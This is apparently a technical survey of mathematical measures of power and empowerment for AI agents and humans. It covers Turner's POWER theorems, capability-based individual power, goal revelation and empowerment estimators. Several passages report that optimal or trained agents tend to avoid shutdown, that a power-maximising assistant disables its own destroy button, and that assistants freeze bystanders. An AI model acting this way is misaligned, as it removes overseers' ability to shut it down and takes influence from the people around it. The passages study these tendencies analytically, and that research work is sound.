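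## Can power be measured by the goals an agent could reach?

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, whether or not anyone would want them. Turner and colleagues instead represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and ask how much reward the best possible policy would collect from a given state. They average this amount over many reward functions to measure how useful the state is to an agent whose goal is unknown.

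The average needs two corrections. The agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in, so Turner and colleagues subtract it. Total reward also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, so they rescale it. The result is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ],

where V*_R(s) is the total reward the best policy can expect from s. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.

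Suppose an agent stands at a junction with k doors, each leading to a different room that it can never leave. It picks the room with the largest reward and receives that reward at every later step:

V*_R(s) − R(s) = (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) max(r₁…r_k) = γ/(1 − γ) × max(r₁…r_k).

The scaling factor cancels, so POWER is the average of the largest of k rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them are below x is x^k, and

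POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = k/(k + 1).

| Rooms (k) | POWER | Empowerment, log₂ k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.585 bits |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.322 bits |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.644 bits |

Both measures rank the junctions in the same order, but an agent with no choice has a POWER of 0.5, because a random room is worth 0.5 on average. POWER also levels off as rooms are added, since the best of ten rooms is usually almost as good as the best of a hundred. This depends on the reward distribution, and extra rooms matter much more when few rooms are valuable. If each room has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, POWER is 1 − 0.99^k for k rooms, which is 0.10 for ten rooms and 0.63 for a hundred.

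### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the main argument with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is the best in the other four. Most of these goals therefore favour staying alive, although none of them rewards survival for its own sake.

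Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every course of action on the left into one available on the right. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states on either side only by going left or right. Then swapping the rewards of the relabelled states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right, so among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour right as left. If the agent also can't return to its starting point after going left, going right leads to at least as much POWER for most rearrangements.

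Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, a weaker condition is enough. It compares the sets of states the agent could end up cycling through and ignores the paths to them. Such agents therefore tend not to stay forever in any particular state. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so the best policy avoids it for most rearrangements of the rewards.

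Seeking POWER isn't always optimal, even in small environments. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state from which the agent can reach three end states, while going northeast leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the northeast. But going northeast is better for two thirds of reward functions, because going north is usually a detour.

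### Does this apply to trained agents?

These theorems concern optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal and may not even be trying to maximise their reward. Turner and Tadepalli point out that although reward changes a network during training, this doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

They reply that optimality isn't necessary. They consider any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into decisions. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be rearranged in n different ways that lead to survival, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. For Pac-Man, n is 2. The condition holds for an agent that picks the best outcome and for many that don't, but it fails for one that always goes left.

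This makes the result apply much more broadly, but it also weakens what "power-seeking" means. An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random isn't seeking anything, yet it survives two times in three and satisfies the condition.

Training might still remove the tendency to seek power, since developers don't choose goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Several goals usually fit that behaviour. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well.

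They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and where it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so we can swap them freely. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown suboptimal, because the agent can then collect the larger reward many times instead of once. With n such states, at least n goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours accepting it. With nine, at least 90% of goals favour avoiding it.

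The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that every goal that fits the training data is equally likely. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because real training probably favours some goals over others, and most new situations resemble old ones in ways that would affect how a learned goal carries over to them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this often doesn't help predict behaviour, because in many situations neither of two options gives more power in any relevant sense. For example, one might offer money and the other allies, with neither containing a copy of the other. The paper considers the claim more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

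The theorems therefore give a reason to expect some trained agents to resist shutdown, but not the probability that a particular agent will. That probability depends on which goals training produces, and counting rearrangements doesn't show which goals those are.

### How capable is this person of reaching this goal?

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it can greatly overstate the agent's power. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy buys the winning ticket but few people would say they have the power to win. They suggest replacing the best policy with the one the agent would actually use. In an environment with five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find, an agent that knows nothing has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all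 five.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make actual behaviour part of the definition from the start. They want AI systems to protect people's power without having to guess what people want. A goal g is a set of states, and the AI system has a model of how a person would act if they pursued each goal. The person's capability for a goal is

C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g,
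C_g(s) = 0 if the interaction has ended outside g,
C_g(s) = γ E[C_g(s')] otherwise.

The expectation is over the next state s', given how the person acts when pursuing g and how everyone else acts. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay.

Suppose a person has two tries to light the k = 0.8 lamp, which is unlit. Each try works 90% of the time, and γ is 0.9. Before the last try, their capability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Before the first, it is 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 0.883. The second try adds only 0.073 because the person rarely needs it and a later success is discounted more.

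Heitzig and Potham combine a person's capabilities into their individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ.

Someone who can attain k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much unreliable capabilities count.

### Why reliability requires an exponent above 1

The formula follows from seven axioms, the first four of which are fairly uncontroversial. Swapping capabilities between goals doesn't change power, and raising any capability increases it. If a goal has the same capability in two states, that capability doesn't affect which state has more power. Adding an unreachable goal doesn't change power. Together, these four axioms imply that power depends on a sum Σ f(C_g), where f is some increasing function.

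Under the reliability axiom, power increases when some capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so f must be strictly convex. Another axiom requires that discounting all capabilities equally never changes which of two states ranks higher. This leaves only f(x) = x^ζ, up to a constant factor, and strict convexity requires ζ to be above 1. Finally, a person's power in two unrelated activities at once should be the sum of their power in each, which gives the logarithm.

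Compare a person who can attain either of two goals 90% of the time with one who can attain the first for certain and the second 80% of the time:

| Capabilities | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | log₂ 1.80 = 0.848 bits | log₂ 1.62 = 0.696 bits |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | log₂ 1.80 = 0.848 bits | log₂ 1.64 = 0.714 bits |

At ζ = 1, only the total matters, so the two people tie. At ζ = 2, the certain goal gains more than the other goal loses.

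The reliability axiom is a value judgement that can be questioned in extreme cases. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which works half the time and otherwise does nothing, and the only goals are the two buttons' results. Their capabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which give −1 bit at ζ = 2. A second person, for whom one result is inevitable and the other impossible, has capabilities of 1 and 0, which give 0 bits, so they score higher despite having no choice.

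The measures also treat a lack of control differently. Suppose a person sets the lamp's switch once and there is no discounting. Their capability is (1 + k)/2 for either a lit or a dark lamp. If the rewards for the two outcomes are independent and uniform, POWER is 1/2 + k/6.

| k | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.585 bits | 0.170 bits |
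| 0.8 | 0.633 | 0.848 bits | 0.696 bits |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2, partly because of cases like the top row. When a person can't influence which of k equally likely outcomes occurs, ζ = 2 gives −log₂ k bits, the negative of the log₂ k bits for a person with full control. This symmetry conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's usual requirement that every state, including the starting one, belong to some goal. Under that requirement, a person always has at least one capability of 1, so individual power can't be negative.

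### What the assessor has to supply

POWER requires a distribution over reward functions, and individual power requires a list of goals. Adding goals to the list can raise individual power without changing what the person can do. If the lamp is always lit, individual power is 0 bits for the goals "lit" and "dark". Adding the goal "lit or broken" raises it to 1 bit, because the person now attains two goals for certain. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variants than others, and suggest using each possible state as a goal to avoid choosing a list. Individual power then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

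Individual power also requires a model of the person's behaviour. Suppose a menu offers k options, each of which attains a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, individual power is 1.80 bits with 5 options, 2.40 bits with 19 and 1.51 bits with 100. The best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about 19. Empowerment would keep rising with the length of the menu, because it takes no account of mistakes.

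This sensitivity makes the measure more realistic if the model is right. If the model is wrong, an AI system might withhold options that a person could have used well, or conclude that people have power they can't exercise. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) warns that faults in training could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models.

### Power depends on what others do

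Suppose a hall lamp has two switches and is lit when both are in the same position. Ann and Ben set them at the same moment, so neither can react to the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle such cases by averaging the other agent's policy into the transition rule:

p(s'|s, a) = Σ_b π_Ben(b|s) p(s'|s, a, b),

where a is Ann's action and b is Ben's. From Ann's point of view, Ben becomes part of the environment. If she knows his habits, her power at ζ = 2, for the goals "lit" and "dark", is:

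| Ben's policy | Ann's capability for each goal | Ann's individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | 1 bit |
| Up nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.696 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | −1 bit |

The wiring and Ann's own options are the same in every row. When several people are present, Heitzig and Potham also average over the goals the others might have.

Ann's capability also depends on what she believes about Ben. If he always chooses "up" but she doesn't know this and guesses, her capability for each goal is 0.5. A binding promise from Ben to choose "up" would raise both capabilities to 1 without changing his behaviour. Heitzig and Potham prove a version of this for an AI system that helps one perfectly rational person. If the person's goals don't depend on whether the system commits, committing in advance to what it would have done anyway gives the person at least as much power as any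 other choice.

Averaging over Ben's policy doesn't show how secure Ann's power is. She has a full bit of power if Ben always chooses "up", but he could start tossing a coin tomorrow. People who rely on an AI assistant are in a similar position. Heitzig and Potham suggest calculating people's power as if the assistant had a small probability of breaking down or turning against them, which would discourage the assistant from making people dependent on it.

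Counting the assistant's help as part of a person's power can also give an AI system a reason to protect itself, even when its objective is meant to protect human power. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that maximises long-term human power can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button enabled unless people would press it too often or lose too much while it is paused.

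### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant helps only its user. The simulated user, bystander and assistant shared a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each moved toward a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four types of assistant. They trained each type either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach the goal it inferred.

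The bystander counted as disempowered if its effective empowerment, measured over three steps, was lower with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% of layouts |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
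| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made no significant difference in the first two rows and a large one in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

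The experiment shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without having any goal that concerns the bystander. The exact percentages are less informative, because any loss counts under the paper's definition, however small, and the results depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moved the box because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the trained one counted as disempowering the bystander. It would not have counted as doing so if it had been compared with an assistant that did nothing.

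Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward.

A sum treats a bit as equally valuable whoever has it. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's individual power in a way that favours those with the least:

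P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is person h's individual power and ξ sets the strength of the preference for equality. At ξ = 1, giving one person 3 bits and another none scores −0.17, while giving each of them 1 bit scores 0. A sum would favour the first arrangement by 3 bits to 2.

### When everyone acts at once

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the user and the bystander followed fixed policies and only the assistant learned. If all the agents seek influence at the same time, no one's policy is given in advance. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* handles this by modelling an agent's actions as a signal that its own later state receives, with everything the others do counted as extra noise. In one dimension, the earlier formula for a noisy channel becomes

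C = ½ log₂(1 + P/(N + J)),

where P is the power of the agent's own signal, N is the ordinary noise, and J is the interference from other agents. With P = 15 and N = 1, an agent alone has 2 bits. If another agent adds interference of J = 4, it has 1 bit.

With several dimensions, each agent can put its effort where the others interfere least, but the others then adjust their effort too. The algorithm updates one agent at a time until none can increase its empowerment by changing its distribution over actions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, and under certain conditions the algorithm reaches the same one from any starting point.

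The researchers first applied this to two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When each acted to increase its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger pendulum typically held itself upright and restrained the weaker one. Pendulums of similar strength could both stand upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would. When one pendulum instead acted to increase the other's empowerment, the other could stand upright with a weaker motor than it would otherwise need.

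They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment-seeking, the flock lined up and each agent lost most of its control over its own direction. When every agent sought its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

The equilibrium covers only the distributions used to calculate empowerment. When choosing its move, each agent assumes that all the others do nothing at that step and picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment. The simulations therefore show what happens when agents account for one another in measuring their influence but not in choosing their actions.

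## When do influence and goal attainment disagree?

Empowerment and individual power often rank situations the same way. For example, both increase when a lamp responds more reliably to its switch. But they can also disagree completely, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed in November 2026. Their proof connects the two through a third quantity, which measures how much a person's behaviour reveals about what they want.

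### Goal revelation

Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. An observer who doesn't know the goal G sees the trajectory ξ, which is the sequence of states that results. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the two:

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s).

If there are four goals, each to enter a different room, and the person can enter any of the rooms, the trajectory shows which goal they had. Revelation is then 2 bits. With N goals, it is at most log₂ N bits. Revelation is zero if the person does the same thing whatever their goal is.

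Revelation can fall short of log₂ N because different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, revelation is at most 1 bit. It can also fall short because different behaviours have the same results, as with a dummy switch.

The main result is a chain of inequalities:

B(s) ≤ Rev(s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s).

E(s) is the person's empowerment over the whole trajectory. I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information from their actual behaviour, measured by someone who doesn't know their goal. B(s) is a lower bound that depends only on N and the person's individual power. The four quantities usually differ, but they all equal 0.531 bits for one press of the k = 0.8 lamp's switch, with the goals "lit" and "dark" and ζ = 1.

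### Why attainable goals show in behaviour

To derive the floor, suppose the observer guesses the goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfies. This requires that no trajectory satisfies two goals. The guess is then right at least as often as the person attains their goal, so the chance of a wrong guess is at most

P = 1 − (1/N) Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where C_g is the person's capability for goal g. (An exponent ζ of 1 or more never makes a capability larger, so including it is safe.)

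Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can still be after making such a guess. Finding out whether the guess was right provides at most h(P) bits. If it was wrong, identifying the goal among the other N − 1 takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits more. Therefore

H(G | ξ, s) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(N − 1),

B(s) = log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1).

The floor is zero if P is no higher than random guessing would give. It rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N bits when the person can attain every goal with certainty. With four goals and a capability of 0.9 for each, the floor is 1.37 bits at ζ = 1 and 1.00 bits at ζ = 2.

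### Why behaviour can't reveal more than actions send

A trajectory can reveal more about a person's goal than their actions alone do, even though the goal affects the trajectory only through those actions. The usual argument against this assumes that the goal and the trajectory are unrelated once the actions are known, which is false when people respond to what they see. Suppose a lamp is lit or dark at random, and a person presses a button whenever its state is the one they wanted. The lamp alone reveals nothing about their goal, but anyone who sees both the lamp and the button can work it out.

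Massey's converse for channels with feedback avoids this problem by going one step at a time. Once one knows the past states and the actions so far, the goal adds nothing about the next state. The goal and the actions together therefore give exactly as much information about that state as the actions alone. One can also split this joint information into what the goal gives and what the actions add once the goal is known. Adding up over all steps gives

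I(A → ξ | s) = Rev(s) + I(A → ξ | G, s).

The last term can't be negative, which proves the middle inequality. This term measures influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of random exploration. If the person's goal and observations fully determine what they do, the term is zero and all the information their actions transmit is about the goal. The agent that always lights the lamp transmits no information because it has only one goal.

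The final inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

### Nine bits that serve no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show that high empowerment does not guarantee that an agent can reach its goals. A person stands outside four rooms, next to a board with seven toggle switches. Each goal is to enter one of the rooms, and the person has three steps. A robot assistant decides whether the doors or the toggles work.

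If the toggles respond, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside, which gives 13 trajectories.

| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
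| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would disable the doors. Adding toggles or steps widens the gap without limit. Counting only final states doesn't fix this, because three steps can produce 64 board arrangements (6 bits) but can put the person in only five places (2.32 bits). The person could use the toggles to signal which room they wanted, which would raise revelation to as much as 2 bits, but they still couldn't enter it.

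The example is a stronger objection to potential empowerment than to effective empowerment. A person who keeps trying the doors sends 0 bits if only the toggles respond and 2 bits if the doors do, so effective empowerment, which is based on the person's actual behaviour, is higher when the doors respond. This would no longer hold if the person gave up on the doors and flipped toggles at random, because that would send 9 bits.

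### Swapped goals

In another example, a person has two possible goals. An interface delivers the one they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Revelation is 0.9 bits. Suppose someone then swaps the two outcomes and the person keeps acting as before.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
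| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap learns just as much as before, because they can infer that a person who keeps ending up in the dark wants light. Empowerment also stays the same, since it doesn't depend on which outcome the person wanted.

The harm depends on the person not adapting. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other button and get their capability of 0.9 back. Adapting should be quick with two buttons but could take much longer with hundreds of commands. In 2022, Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out a similar problem with scrambled key bindings. Their remedy assumed that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface. Measuring capability directly avoids this assumption but requires a model of how the person would pursue each goal.

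Real goals also overlap, which the floor B(s) doesn't allow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore prove another floor. Let p be how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and r the chance that their trajectory satisfies a goal picked at random. Then

Rev(s) ≥ p log₂(p/r) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − r)].

When r is 30%, revelation is at least 0.77 bits if people attain their goal 80% of the time (p = 80%) and at least 0.51 bits if they never attain it (p = 0%). High revelation is therefore a good sign only if p is larger than r.

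### How often do the measures disagree?

The toggles and the swap are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Each state has eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. The person wants one of the five outcomes and picks the action most likely to produce it. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

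| Measures compared | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Pairs of states ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.751 | 88% |
| Revelation and floor | 0.619 | 81% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | 79% |

The floor always rises with individual power here, so the last row also compares empowerment with individual power.

The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the highest revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so this agreement is well above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. Disagreements were usually mild. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

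The design favours agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so there are no useless toggles, and every goal matches its own outcome, so nothing is swapped. Introducing either problem could remove the agreement entirely. Each run also lasts only one step, so there can be no differences in timing that are irrelevant to every goal. Even without these complications, the correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

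### Empowerment as a radius

Salge and colleagues proposed in 2013 that seeking empowerment would help an AI system with a range of goals, even if nobody had specified a task. They noted an exception for goal states that offer little empowerment, because an agent that seeks empowerment won't go to them. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved part of this hypothesis and found further exceptions.

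They start by giving empowerment a geometric meaning. From a state s, each policy produces some probability distribution over future states. Let 𝒫(s) be the set of all the distributions the agent can produce. Then

E(s) = min_q max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s)} D_KL(p ‖ q).

Empowerment is the smallest worst-case error an observer can achieve when forecasting the agent's future state with a single distribution q, without knowing the agent's policy. If error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, empowerment is the radius of the set of future-state distributions that the agent's policies can produce, with the best q at the centre.

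For example, with the worn fan switch, the best forecast is a 20% chance that the fan runs. The distance from this forecast is 0.322 bits whether the switch is off or on, and this equals the channel's capacity.

To see why this works in general, let p_z be the distribution that skill z produces and p̄ the average over skills. For any forecast q,

E_z[D_KL(p_z ‖ q)] = I(Z; S₊ | s) + D_KL(p̄ ‖ q).

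The left side is an average, so it can't exceed the worst-case error, and neither can the information on the right. A standard theorem about channel capacity shows that the information equals the worst-case error when the agent uses the best skills and the forecast is p̄. Every skill the agent then uses is the same distance from the centre.

Earlier researchers had noticed that states with high empowerment tend to be central, and the theorem makes this precise. This centre can differ from the physical one. In one of Ji and colleagues' grids, a key at the end of a hallway opens areas that the agent can't otherwise enter. An agent trained to seek empowerment fetched the key, then went to the middle of the grid. Without the key, it would have had a smaller radius in the same square.

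Ji and colleagues also relate empowerment to bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms. Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts to reach some state from s. Its empowerment is the average of

log₂(expected attempts with random skills) − log₂(expected attempts with one chosen skill),

for the best set of skills, where the average is over skills and the states they lead to. At a junction with four doors, picking doors at random takes four attempts on average to reach a given room, while picking the right door takes one. The difference is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. In an 8×8 grid with a dividing wall, the gap in the wall had high empowerment. With a short horizon, so did the middle of each half. The formula holds for every state, though, so it doesn't prove that bottlenecks always score highly. The evidence for that comes from the grids.

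### A guarantee for unknown rewards

The theorem that bears most directly on Salge and colleagues' hypothesis concerns an agent that learns its skills before it knows the task. Someone then draws a random reward for each state, and the agent uses whichever skill has the highest expected reward. The rewards are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so an agent with only one skill would earn nothing on average. Let J(s) be the average reward of the best skill. Ji and colleagues prove that

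J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

for information in natural units, which comes to about 0.34 of reward per bit.

The proof has two steps, both of which use the distance u between a typical skill's distribution and the average over skills:

1. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of two options, a given skill and the average over all skills. The reward difference between those two is normally distributed with a spread of u, so choosing the better one earns at least u/√(2π).
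2. Skills can send a lot of information only if their distributions are far from the average. The information is at most c × u.

The guarantee is closest to the true value when the agent has firm control over a few outcomes. It becomes looser as the number of outcomes grows.

### When more empowerment means less reward

A guaranteed minimum doesn't ensure that the state with more empowerment is the better one. Ji and colleagues compare two starting points. From the first, the agent can reliably choose either of two outcomes. From the second, it can aim at any of three, but it hits its target only 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two.

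| Starting point | Empowerment | Reward, Ji and colleagues' scaling | Reward, variance of 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, 100% reliable | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three outcomes, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three outcomes, 80% reliable | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

In their version, the three blurred outcomes give more reward despite the lower empowerment. Part of this difference comes from their scaling, which makes the variance of the reward equal to the number of outcomes (2 in the first case and 3 in the second). If both starting points belonged to one environment with the same variance everywhere, the reliable pair would give slightly more reward. Raising the reliability to 80% would again give the three outcomes more reward despite lower empowerment, so the objection still holds with slightly different numbers.

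Which case has more individual power depends on ζ, which sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. If each outcome is a goal, the 77% case has 1.20 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.82 bits at ζ = 2, while the reliable pair has 1 bit at both.

The disagreement can be much larger in continuous worlds. Suppose a robot can place its hand at any of 1,024 positions within a circle one millimetre wide. Ignoring discounting, that gives it 10 bits of influence. If the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the best and worst positions differ by no more than a thousandth of a point. Ji and colleagues prove that this difference can be arbitrarily small, however many bits the agent has. The result depends on smooth rewards, so it doesn't apply to tasks like threading a needle, where a fraction of a millimetre matters a great deal.

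The guarantee also assumes that rewards vary equally in all directions. Suppose they vary only among the three blurred outcomes, and the reliable pair always gives zero reward. An agent that seeks empowerment still goes to the pair, where its choice makes no difference. In the extreme case, an agent chooses among rooms that are always equally good. Its empowerment grows with the number of rooms, but J(s) is zero. The toggle board also fails because no goal depends on the toggles.

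### What is left of the hypothesis?

Empowerment does help with unknown goals when those goals are spread evenly over a limited number of distinct states. An earlier theorem, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), depends on a similar condition. If rewards are uniformly distributed over states, the person can eventually reach every state and the horizon is long enough, then

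√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how consistently the person pursues reward. In the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant that increased a simulated player's effective empowerment scored 72 in one kitchen and 91 in another, compared with 59 and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. The paper also gives an everyday exception. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

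Experiments with language models fit the same pattern. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that effective empowerment correlated strongly with average performance in text games, web browsing and tool use. In the text games, they drew the goals at random from the available squares or puzzle positions, which is close to the condition under which the theory predicts a correlation. A model with high empowerment might still do badly at a narrow set of tasks that depend on something it can't control.

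Researchers can bring empowerment closer to people's goals by choosing which variables it covers. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without any external reward in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. It reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of exploring without rewards. They defined empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, because an agent that sought control over its own health might learn skills for losing it. In another test, they put a simulated ant in an arena with a ball. The ant walked to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered every variable, and to the ball when it covered only the ball's position. These results are impressive for agents with no task, but the choice of variables already contains some knowledge of what is worth controlling. For example,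 many of Crafter's achievements involve collecting or making things that go into the inventory.

The horizon also matters. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) trains agents to seek empowerment before they receive a task. In a grid from the paper, most states had almost the same 32-step empowerment.

Low empowerment is more informative than high empowerment. If it is zero, every policy leads to the same distribution of outcomes, so no choice can help with any goal that depends on those outcomes. The chain of inequalities extends this to partial control. A person needs at least 1.37 bits of empowerment to have an average capability of 0.9 for four separate goals. If an assistant's changes left them with only 1 bit, one could conclude, without knowing which goal they held, that they had lost some of that capability. With 9 bits, one would still have to check whether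 the doors opened.

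## How can power be estimated from experience?

Low empowerment can show that someone has lost the ability to reach their goals, but only if an assessor can measure empowerment. The examples so far gave the probability of every result of every action, whereas an agent that learns from experience has only a record of what it tried and what happened next.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes two obstacles to calculating power exactly. First, the transition rule is usually unknown, and accurate models of an environment are hard to learn. Second, even with a perfect model, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to go through every action sequence and every state. For N actions, K steps and S states, the amount of computation grows in proportion to N^K × S². With five actions and a grid of 400 squares, this product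 is 500 million for five steps and about 1.6 trillion for ten. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20×20 pixels, there are 2^400 possible states, too many for any computer to list.

### Guessing the action from the result

Many estimators avoid using the transition rule by training a decoder, a model that infers from the result which action the agent took. If the decoder is accurate, different actions must have had distinguishable results.

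Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a lower bound on mutual information in 2003. For an agent in state s, the information can be written as

I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S',s).

The first term is easy to calculate because the agent knows its own policy. The second depends on p(a|s,s'), the true probability of each action given the result, which is unknown. Let q(a|s,s') be the decoder's probability instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions can't be negative, so on average

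E[log₂ p(a|s,s')] ≥ E[log₂ q(a|s,s')].

The left side equals −H(A|S',s). Substituting the right side gives

I(A;S'|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log₂ q(a|s,s')].

The two sides differ by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, so a perfect decoder makes the bound exact. The average on the right can be estimated from sampled experience alone, and training the decoder to increase it is ordinary supervised learning.

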